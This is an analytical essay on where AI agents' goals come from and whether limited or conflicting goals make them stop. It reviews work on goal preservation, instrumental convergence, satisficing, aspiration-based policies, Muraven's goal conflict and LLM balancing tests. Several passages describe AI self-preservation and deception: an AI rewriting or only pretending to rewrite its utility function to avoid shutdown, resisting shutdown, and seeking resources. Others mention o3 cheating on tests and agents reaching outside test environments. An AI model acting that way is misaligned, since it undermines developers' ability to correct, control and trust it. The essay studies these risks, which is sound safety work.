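Another reply is to give each goal its own value, so that some goals are better to attain than others. In *La VIDA*, Addison (2026) imagines a household robot called Alfred that loses its family during a sea voyage and ends up on a desert island. Its battery is full but there is nothing to vacuum, so it needs new goals that are useful on the island and suit its skills and character.

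Alfred's motivation system contains numerical settings for five personality traits and ten values, such as achievement and conformity. It also stores the robot's roles, its drives and a record of how earlier goals turned out. The system ranks possible goals by how well they fit this profile, how useful they are and how urgent they are. A goal's urgency grows while it waits and drops to zero when Alfred selects it, which makes Alfred less likely to keep choosing the same easy goal.

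Addison compared a version with the motivation system to one without it, over 100 runs of up to seven goals each. The motivated version generally collected more utility. But the version without the system stayed in the family home, where its three goals were to clean, maintain itself and recharge. The motivated version was on the island and could also cook, farm and explore, so the extra utility may have come from the extra goals. Addison calls the results "far from conclusive" and suggests repeating the test with many randomly generated settings.

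The design avoids trivial goals, at least in principle, because Addison wrote the utility of each goal into the program by hand, on a scale from 0 to 20. Alfred also picks its goals from a prepared library rather than inventing them. The motivation system therefore determines which goals are worth pursuing, and Alfred uses attainment only to recognize when it has achieved one.

### Goals as descriptions of reward

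Rolf and Asada (2014) argue in *Where do goals come from?* that a goal describes a desire that a lower system of rewards or values has already determined, and is not itself a source of motivation. If a hungry agent has the goal of getting a sandwich, the goal summarises which states of the world its hunger makes rewarding. Flipping a switch would be a poor goal for this agent, because it brings no underlying reward.

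They also show how an agent could extract goals from rewards. Let c be the situation and a the action. They write the reward as

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a).

Here h(c) is the goal that the situation calls for, f(a) is the outcome of the action, and the first term is the squared distance between them. One of the other two terms depends only on the situation, and the other only on the action. Rolf and Asada prove that any reward function can take this form. In one experiment, they used this form to recommend news articles, and the learned goals worked better than standard ways of compressing the data. In another, a simulated agent received rewards for looking at conspicuous things. It learned to treat objects as goals, to recognise its own hand, and to reach for the objects.

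The proof is less informative about motivation than it seems. Suppose the reward is simply c × a, where a is how hard the agent pushes, from 0 to 10. This has no target, since more is always better when c is positive. But it can still be written in the required form:

c × a = −½(c − a)² + ½c² + ½a².

In the first term, the agent's goal is to make a equal to c, so if c is 1, the goal is to push with a force of 1. But the agent gets the most reward by pushing with a force of 10, because the last term outweighs the distance to the goal. So describing a reward in terms of goals doesn't show that those goals explain what the agent does.

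The view answers the trivial-goal argument by giving up attainment as the basic motive, but it leaves open where the rewards come from. Evolution gave animals needs such as hunger, whereas an artificial agent gets its most basic rewards from its designers. As a theory of people, the view also fits poorly with the evidence that goals can themselves make an arbitrary image rewarding. The view and the evidence could both be right if lasting needs shape people's goals and those goals then determine what counts as success in a particular task.

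### Games that people invent

People often choose goals with no obvious payoff. One man, for example, set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a study of how people invent such goals. The researchers put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, asked them to propose a single-player game, and collected 98 games. They then translated each game by hand into a short program that scores a record of someone's behaviour.

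The programs showed both common sense and originality. People usually threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls. The five most common program components accounted for almost half of all uses, while half of the 126 components appeared only once.

Davidson and colleagues then built a system to invent new games. It describes each program by 89 features, such as its size and whether its parts relate to one another. It learns to give real games higher scores than versions damaged by random changes. A search procedure then alters programs at random and keeps the best-scoring one of each type, so it finds many kinds of good games.

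A separate group of 100 people rated real and generated games on seven qualities, including fun and creativity. Ratings for generated games of the same types as games people had invented showed no statistically significant difference from those for real games on any of the seven. The group rated generated games of new types as less human-like, less fun to play and harder to understand. Some combined sensible parts, such as throwing a golf ball and placing a block, that didn't form a coherent game.

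The system selects games by a standard learned from what people had chosen, not by the score inside each game. The same language could express a game that gives a point for holding a ball, and a player who only wanted points would choose it. The learned standard becomes less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of goal. The study doesn't explain why people found their own games worth playing.

### Whether an agent could change its final goal

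The trivial-goal argument assumes that an agent judges a new goal by the reward it would get after adopting it. A realistic agent judges the future by its present goal, so it would refuse to swap deliveries for the light switch.

Goal preservation is the idea that a rational agent will normally protect its final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that makes paperclips and considers changing its goal to making thumbtacks. The AI judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, so it will usually keep the old one.

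In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) thinks this argument fails for an AI with a general understanding of the world. He uses "full autonomy" in the philosophical sense of deciding one's own goal. He first considers two objections to goal preservation. One is that people sometimes change their deepest goals. Its defenders can answer that people are muddled products of evolution and never had a single final goal. The other is that holding on to an absurd goal seems unintelligent. Defenders can answer that a machine's standards may differ from ours. Totschnig finds both answers plausible enough to look for a better objection.

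Totschnig's own case has two parts. The first is about meaning, and starts from the same point as Herd and colleagues' representation drift. He borrows the philosopher Steve Petersen's example of an AI that has used up all the paper, and everyone who could use a paperclip, to make paperclips. The example raises the question of whether objects that nothing can ever use are still paperclips. An AI that decides they aren't would stop well before that point. Totschnig argues that precise technical definitions don't settle the question, because they depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong.

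This is a good argument that a goal's wording doesn't determine an agent's behaviour. But reinterpreting a goal may not amount to autonomy, because the agent may still be trying to do what the goal always required.

The other part of Totschnig's argument is about whether goals are valid. A general AI would know that people justify goals by appealing to values. Totschnig concludes that it would regard a goal without such a basis as irrelevant, and would adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised. He considers four theories of where values come from, including the objective world and the agent's own will, and expects the AI to change its original goal whichever theory is correct. In his view, this makes both the fear of a paperclip-making AI and the hope of a permanently obedient one unfounded.

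The weak point in Totschnig's argument is the step from understanding to motivation. An AI could know that nothing justifies making paperclips and still rank its actions by how many paperclips they produce. An AI can recognise a standard and still not act on it, as happened when o3 cheated on METR's tests. His argument also faces a regress problem. If an AI drops a goal because it conflicts with a value it already holds, that value was its real final goal, and the argument for goal preservation applies to the value instead. Totschnig needs an AI to be able to discover a value it didn't hold before and be motivated by it, which his opponents deny.

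His argument shows that designers can't count on a learning agent to keep its goal just because they wrote the goal down, but not that the agent will end up with better goals.

### Rewriting a goal to win trust

Miller and colleagues accept the logic of goal preservation but find cases where the same logic favors changing the goal. Suppose the paperclip maker could make 1,000 paperclips, but there is a 90 percent chance that its worried developers will switch it off first, so its expected output is 100. If it visibly rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to the developers' wishes, it might make only 500, but the chance of being switched off might fall to 10 percent. Its expected output would then be 450, which makes the rewrite the better plan even by the standard of the old goal.

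The change has to score higher under the old utility function than keeping that function would. In most cases, the agent must therefore care how others treat it, and they must be able to see at least part of its utility function. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule out such a change, because it assumes that modifications affect the world only through the agent's later actions. In this case, other agents respond to the modification itself.

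The same reasoning applies to promises and threats. If an AI promises Alice a reward for helping it, it has no reason to give her the reward once she has helped, and she may foresee this and refuse. The AI could get her help by visibly making itself dislike breaking promises. But it would do even better by only pretending to change, so she has reason to demand evidence. Such evidence is hard to provide because developers can't yet reliably read a trained network's goals.

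A series of reasonable changes can also lead an agent to work against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maker now works against paperclips. It could have prevented this by allowing only later changes that were also acceptable under its original goal, but that restriction would have made it a less trustworthy ally.

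These pressures depend on other agents having some power over the AI. If the AI is by far the strongest agent, Miller and colleagues expect it not to change its utility function.

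## Whether the agent stops, and whether rival goals restrain it

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible never reaches a point where it has finished. An obvious remedy is to give it a goal it can finish, such as making 32 paperclips or delivering one parcel. If the agent wants only to attain that goal, it should do a modest amount of work and then stop.

### Why a finished agent might keep going

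The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, doubts that a limited goal guarantees limited behaviour. His argument, which uses the example of the 32 paperclips, runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent is never completely certain that it has reached its goal.
2. With more checks and more resources, it can raise the probability that it has.
3. Nothing else matters to the agent.
4. So it always has a reason to do more.

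Suppose the delivery robot has put down the parcel and is 99 percent sure that this is the right door. A second look would let it catch and correct nine out of ten mistakes, raising the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999. The gain is only 0.009, but if the check has no downside for the robot, it is still worth making. Another independent check of the same quality adds 0.0009, the next adds 0.00009, and the gains keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

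Repeating the same check would soon stop helping, because a camera that misread the door number once will probably misread it again. But the robot would then have a reason to get a second camera, then perhaps more computing power to compare the images, and a lock so that nobody can move the parcel.

The argument applies to an agent whose goal is about the world. Such a goal protects the agent from wireheading but also exposes it to endless checking. By contrast, a robot whose goal is a single point from its counter can be practically certain of success once the counter has moved, but it would fake the point if faking were easier than delivering.

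Premise 3 is the easiest to attack. Bostrom himself says that the agent keeps testing only while no other action has a higher expected utility. If each check reduced the robot's utility by 0.0001 of a success, it would make two checks and skip the third, which would add only 0.00009. A tiny penalty is enough to stop the checking, but the agent's own utility function has to include it. A robot that pays for its own electricity could plug into someone else's socket. To be safe, the designer would have to include a penalty for everything the robot might use up or damage.

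A deadline also helps the agent stop. If the goal is for the parcel to be at the door at five o'clock, nothing the robot does after five can change whether it was there, so it has no reason to continue. It might still do a great deal before then.

### Instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described such tendencies as "basic drives" that an AI will have unless something counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without feeling an urge to, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

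The table gives Bostrom's five main examples, with some of the exceptions he allows.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | An agent that is switched off can't finish or repair its work | An identical copy could take over |
| Keeping its final goal | Its later self will pursue the goal only if it still has it | Others would trust it more with a different goal |
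| Better reasoning and knowledge | It makes better decisions | It can rely on expert advice, or thinking costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | Development costs more than it brings in |
| More resources | It can build, compute and defend more | Rivals already hold them, or it can't put them to cheap use |

The sea squirt is one exception in nature. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

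The last row matters most for agents with limited goals. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere, to calculate better plans for that region and to defend it. Discounting the future doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a spacecraft launched at time t costs c and brings back resources worth b one step later. From today's point of view, the launch is worth

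γᵗ(γb − c).

If γb is greater than c, this is positive for every t, because discounting shrinks c along with b when the launch is far away.

The thesis establishes that an agent has a reason to do these things, but the reason may be weak. Before the robot sets off, a shutdown would deprive it of almost a whole success. After delivery, a shutdown would deprive it only of the chance to make another check, worth 0.009 of a success. Its motive to resist is then about 100 times weaker, and a fairly minor competing consideration could outweigh it. A robot that wants to deliver as many parcels as possible never reaches this stage. An attainable goal therefore makes an agent safer, provided that the agent also cares about something else.

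Bostrom's argument is also strongest for an agent without serious rivals. He accepts that an agent that may face equally powerful competitors must weigh strategic considerations that nobody fully understands. The argument also concerns agents that compare their options by expected utility. An agent that has learned in training to hand in work once it looks finished may do so without making that comparison.

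Training can also teach persistence. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems from test environments, and both firms attribute this largely to the agents' pursuit of assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites cheating and persistence when tasks seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and goals adopted from other agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

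### Aiming at a target instead of a maximum

Extra checks appeal to an agent because it always prefers a higher probability of success. The simplest way for a designer to remove that preference is to build a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, say one with at least a 95 percent chance of success. A satisficer has no reason to go beyond 95 percent, but it would still accept a plan that involves taking over the building, because that plan also meets the threshold.

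*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more controlled design. In place of a reward function, the agent receives one or more measured quantities and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called an aspiration. For instance, someone might send the agent to buy ten apples or oranges at no more than one euro each. The quantities are apples, oranges and money spent, and the aspiration contains every combination of ten pieces of fruit that costs ten euros or less, so buying an eleventh apple would not improve the result.

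For a single quantity with a single target value, the basic algorithm is:

1. For every situation and action, work out the lowest and highest expected total that the agent could still bring about.
2. Pick any action. If the target lies within that action's range, take it.
3. If the target lies outside the range, aim for the nearest value inside it, and pick a second action whose range lies on the other side of the target. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
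4. After seeing what happens, set a new target at the same relative position in the new range, and repeat.

Suppose a robot has to bring an average of 5 chairs to a hall. It can bring between 2 and 4 with a hand cart, and between 8 and 12 with a lorry. It aims for 4 when it takes the cart and 8 when it takes the lorry. Taking the cart three times in four gives an average of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

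Suppose the robot also has a trolley, which can bring between 3 and 7 chairs. The target of 5 lies inside this range, so the robot can take the trolley. Half the time the lift is working and the range becomes 4 to 10; otherwise it becomes 2 to 4. The old target was halfway between the limits, so the robot aims for the new halfway point, which is 7 with the lift and 3 without it, for an average that is still 5.

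Dima and colleagues prove that their method meets any achievable aspiration, whichever actions the agent picks in the second step. The proof assumes that the number of situations is finite, that the agent can't return to an earlier situation (counting the steps is enough to ensure this), and that its model of the environment is correct. When there are several quantities, the agent steers between a small set of reference policies. They conjecture, based on experiments in random environments, that the number of attempts needed to find these policies grows in proportion to the number of quantities. Early results suggest that an agent could also learn the ranges by trial and error, at least for one quantity.

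A maximiser usually has one or a few best plans, while an agent with an aspiration often has many acceptable ones. Dima and colleagues want to use this freedom to make the agent safer. The agent could prefer actions with predictable results, actions similar to what people do in the same situation, or actions that keep it out of positions where it could cause disorder. These criteria are heuristics, with no proof that they make an agent safe. They also advise against maximising these criteria, and suggest choosing partly at random as a protection, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

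An older design, the quantilizer, relies mainly on this kind of randomness. For example, it might choose at random from the best tenth of the actions that people would take, ranked by expected return. No action is then more than ten times as likely as it would be if a person were choosing.

An agent can meet a target on average and still produce extreme results. A heating system could average 20 degrees by producing 0 degrees half the time and 40 the other half, which is one reason to prefer predictable results. If the robot's target is a 0.99 probability of delivery, it has no reason to make a check that raises the probability to 0.999, because that overshoots the target. But a robot that could deliver with certainty would have to fail deliberately one time in a hundred. A target range from 0.95 to 1 avoids this but again allows endless checking, which the safety criteria would then have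 to prevent. An ambitious target also removes most of the robot's freedom. If it has to bring 12 chairs, it must take the lorry and do everything it can.

This design solves part of the stopping problem by removing the motivating signal. The agent still follows a goal, but it doesn't choose actions by how much it expects them to increase any quantity.

### Several goals that get in each other's way

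Muraven's *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (March 2017) keeps the motivating signals and adds more of them. It proposes an agent with several independent goals, each with its own feedback loop. The goals conflict because the agent can do only one thing at a time, so it has to select one goal and suppress the others.

The agent's choice depends on the value of a goal and the chance of reaching it, but also on habit and cues in the surroundings. The agent also tends to favour actions that serve several goals at once. Studying in a group, for example, serves both achievement and friendship, although a student might learn more alone.

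Muraven describes four reasons for switching to another goal:

- The agent has satisfied the present goal.
- Something blocks it. If a locked door stands between the agent and an injured person, the agent should look for another way in before it gives up on helping.
- A cue signals that another important goal is within reach, as when a phone chimes while someone is writing.
- The agent becomes fatigued. The longer it suppresses its other goals, the weaker the suppression gets, until even an enjoyable and successful activity gives way.

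The robot at the door has to weigh a third check against a low battery and the parcels still waiting. Almost any of these would outweigh a gain of 0.00009. If a faulty reading kept the robot there anyway, fatigue would eventually make it leave. Muraven expects the same mechanism to limit the damage from a badly specified goal, since that goal would be only one among many. He accepts that the agent would be easily distracted, would give up more often and might be less efficient.

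### How two needs share one agent

Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula, which treats reward as a reduction in the body's total distance from its ideal state, makes this kind of balance precise. Suppose an agent has two needs, 4 and 3 units from their ideal levels. With n = 4 and m = 2, its drive is

D = √(4⁴ + 3⁴) = √337 = 18.36.

The table shows what it can earn by reducing either need.

| Change | New drive | Reward |
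|---|---|---|
| One unit off the larger need | √(3⁴ + 3⁴) = 12.73 | 5.63 |
| One unit off the smaller need | √(4⁴ + 2⁴) = 16.49 | 1.87 |
| All three units off the smaller need | √(4⁴ + 0⁴) = 16.00 | 2.36 |

Reducing the larger need by one unit earns the agent more than eliminating the smaller one. Once both needs are at 3, reducing either by one unit earns 2.88. The other need is then larger, so the agent reduces that one next and continues to alternate between them. If the drive were the sum of the two distances, every unit would earn 1 and the agent would have no reason to balance the needs.

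As with a single need, the agent can rest once both needs are at their ideal levels. But it may still be unsure of the exact levels, and could reduce its expected drive by getting better sensors. The argument about endless checking therefore still applies, but it is much weaker while any other need is unmet.

A need that the agent can't meet causes more trouble, because it can lead the agent to neglect one it could easily meet. Suppose the larger need is 10 units from its ideal level and almost out of the agent's control. Removing a smaller need of 3 units then earns a reward of only 0.40, although it would earn 9 if it were the agent's only need. A gamble with a 5 percent chance of taking one unit off the larger need has an expected reward of 0.95, so the agent would take the gamble instead. Muraven's rule that a blocked goal should give way would prevent this, but the formula doesn't include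 it.

### Where rival goals agree

Muraven himself describes how conflict between goals can waste effort, since progress towards one goal may move the agent further from another. The agent then undoes its own work while appearing to keep a balance. For example, a robot whose charger and parcels are at opposite ends of a corridor might turn round halfway each time the neglected need became the larger one. The designer could make the robot switch only when the rival need is larger by some margin. That would save effort, but a wide margin would bring back some of the single-mindedness that conflict is supposed to prevent.

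How the goals combine also matters. If the agent adds them up, it has one goal with several parts, and Bostrom's argument applies to the total. An agent that is 99.9 percent sure it has achieved each part can keep checking all of them. Muraven avoids a single total by treating the goals as separate agents within one decision-maker.

I think the most serious objection to relying on conflict between goals for safety is that different goals can require the same means. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with nearly every goal, so none of the agent's goals gives it much reason not to seek them. Muraven's agent even prefers actions that serve several goals at once. Conflict may stop a robot from guarding one parcel forever, but it does little to stop the robot from seeking control of the building, which would help with parcels, charging and repairs.

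Giving an agent the basic human motives on Muraven's list would make the problem worse. The list includes gaining control and increasing one's resources under competence, and dominance under relatedness. An agent modelled closely on people would therefore want some of the things that Bostrom expects other agents to want only as means, and would want them for their own sake.

Muraven argues that an agent with human goals would be aligned with people from the start, but people have human goals and often harm one another. A balance among an agent's goals protects people only if some of those goals concern people and carry enough weight. Muraven allows for ethical rules that override everything else, but warns that strong training against ever hurting a human might leave an agent unable to give an injection.

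Mistakes in a system's goals would be hard to correct. Muraven thinks changing or removing a goal after training would probably make the whole system fail, and he counts this resistance to change as a strength. He also says each system may need its own tests, because each develops its goals through its own training.

### The evidence on fatigue

Muraven draws confidence from his belief that the design already works in people, but this is doubtful for fatigue. He relies on ego depletion, the idea that exercising self-control leaves less of it for the next task. In a typical experiment, half the participants start with a task that demands self-control, and the others start with an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control. If this idea is right, the first group should do worse on it.

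In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) report that their meta-analysis of published studies, which Muraven cites, found that tired participants performed 0.62 standard deviations worse than rested ones on average (d = 0.62). This means the average tired participant does worse than about 73 percent of rested ones. Another meta-analysis found signs of bias from small studies and put the corrected effect close to zero.

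Groups of laboratories then ran tests of the effect, with plans registered in advance. Hagger and Chatzisarantis led the first. Another, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), repeated an experiment that had found a medium-sized effect. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues had each laboratory use one of two procedures.

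| Project | Laboratories | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and Chatzisarantis | 23 | 2,141 | Failed to replicate the effect |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | d = 0.10, or 0.16 without people who may have answered at random |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | d = 0.06, not statistically significant |

Defenders of the effect criticize the studies' methods. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, argues that the first project's tiring task may not have been tiring enough. In the original task, participants got used to crossing out every letter e and then had to override the habit, but the replication left out the step that formed the habit. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the study by Vohs and colleagues doesn't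 settle whether ego depletion exists.

Vohs and colleagues found that their data were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of about the size they had expected (d = 0.30). When they included the participants they had planned to exclude, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. It also seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue. So there may be a small effect, but even at d = 0.10, the average tired participant would do worse than only 54 percent of rested ones. An effect that weak is unlikely to be what keeps people from pursuing their goals to excess, though a laboratory task may tire people less than a day's work does.

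An engineer could build fatigue into a machine even if people don't have it. Suppose the robot suppresses a rival goal with a strength of 10, which halves every hour, and the rival goal has a strength of 3. The robot would switch to the rival goal after about an hour and 44 minutes. But this would be a new mechanism that needs its own tests, and human experience couldn't be used as evidence for it. A simple time limit might have much the same effect. Either one would interrupt a rescue as readily as a pointless check, unless the designer added an override.

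### Goals that grow out of conflict

In 2025 Muraven proposed that conflict between goals is also the source of an agent's more complex goals. His example is an infant who wants both to be close to a caregiver and to explore. The desire to explore grows while the infant is held and can't explore, and the desire for closeness grows while the infant is on the floor. Neither need stays satisfied for long, so the infant could go back and forth indefinitely.

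A behaviour that partly serves both needs resolves the conflict. The infant may learn that a smile from across the room can stand in for being held, and can then explore further. Seeing the smile becomes a goal of its own. Muraven suggests that children later come to want praise, good grades and acceptance by society in the same way. One child may find that reading wins approval and satisfies curiosity, while another gets approval and a sense of competence from sport.

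To build an artificial agent in this way, designers would start with a few concrete goals that are easy to measure, including some desire for human approval. The agent would develop its long-term goals by trying out behaviours that reduce conflict and keeping those that work. Designers would therefore not need to define something like human welfare. The proposal also partly explains where an agent's lower goals come from, which the theory of feedback loops does not explain. But it is based on child development, and Muraven does not test it in an artificial agent.

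Muraven calls the process chaotic because small differences in experience can lead to different goals. One agent's good behavior would therefore be only limited evidence of how the next one trained from the same start would behave. He hopes that good "parents" and a supportive environment would steer the outcome, as they tend to with children, and that a society of agents with different goals would keep each one in check. But different agents may want the same resources, a problem that also arises when goals conflict within a single agent.

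For an infant, a smile works as a substitute for being held because the caregiver who smiles will usually come when needed. But an agent that has come to value signs of approval for their own sake could get them through flattery. The mechanism would reinforce the agent's flattery just as it reinforces the infant's progress, because both reduce conflict.

### Language models with two goals to balance

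Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep several limited goals in balance. They ran each task ten times per model, for 100 steps per run, on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models received the rules, the full history and a separate score for each goal.

In the simplest task, a model had to keep one level near its target. At each step it chose how much to add, and random changes then moved the level up or down. It earned a point for each unit it added, but if the level was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded. When the level was too high, they waited for it to fall.

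With two such levels, both models sometimes pushed one of them far beyond its target. The levels were independent, so a model could have handled each one as before. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps and then kept adding to the second level, which ended 227 units above its target of 100. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 units in a single step, and finished almost 11,000 units too high. Near the end, such a step earned a few hundred points for the units added and lost about 110,000 for the excess, so the model would have had to stop adding to maximise its score.

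Another task had two goals with no upper limit. A model could add a total of ten units per step across the two goals, and each unit earned fewer points as that goal's total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put everything into the first goal and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last ten units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 on the second goal, and it also lost points for the imbalance. Telling the models to keep the goals balanced helped but didn't prevent such failures.

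Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have failed because they copied their own recent actions instead of returning to the instructions, or because they fell back on a habit of maximising when uncertain. They also suggest that training that simply adds up different rewards may have taught the models to concentrate on one. The experiments can't show which of these explanations are right. The paper doesn't report how often each failure occurred, and both models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may well pass the same tests.

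The failures do show that writing several goals into a prompt doesn't produce the kind of conflict Muraven intends. In his design, a neglected goal gains strength until the agent attends to it. In these tests, a neglected goal was only a number in a growing record, and the models could keep ignoring it. A few lines of ordinary code that top up any level that is too low and otherwise wait would have passed the two-level task. For an agent built on a language model, it may therefore be safer to have a separate program track the distance to each goal and choose the next one, and to use the model only to do the work.
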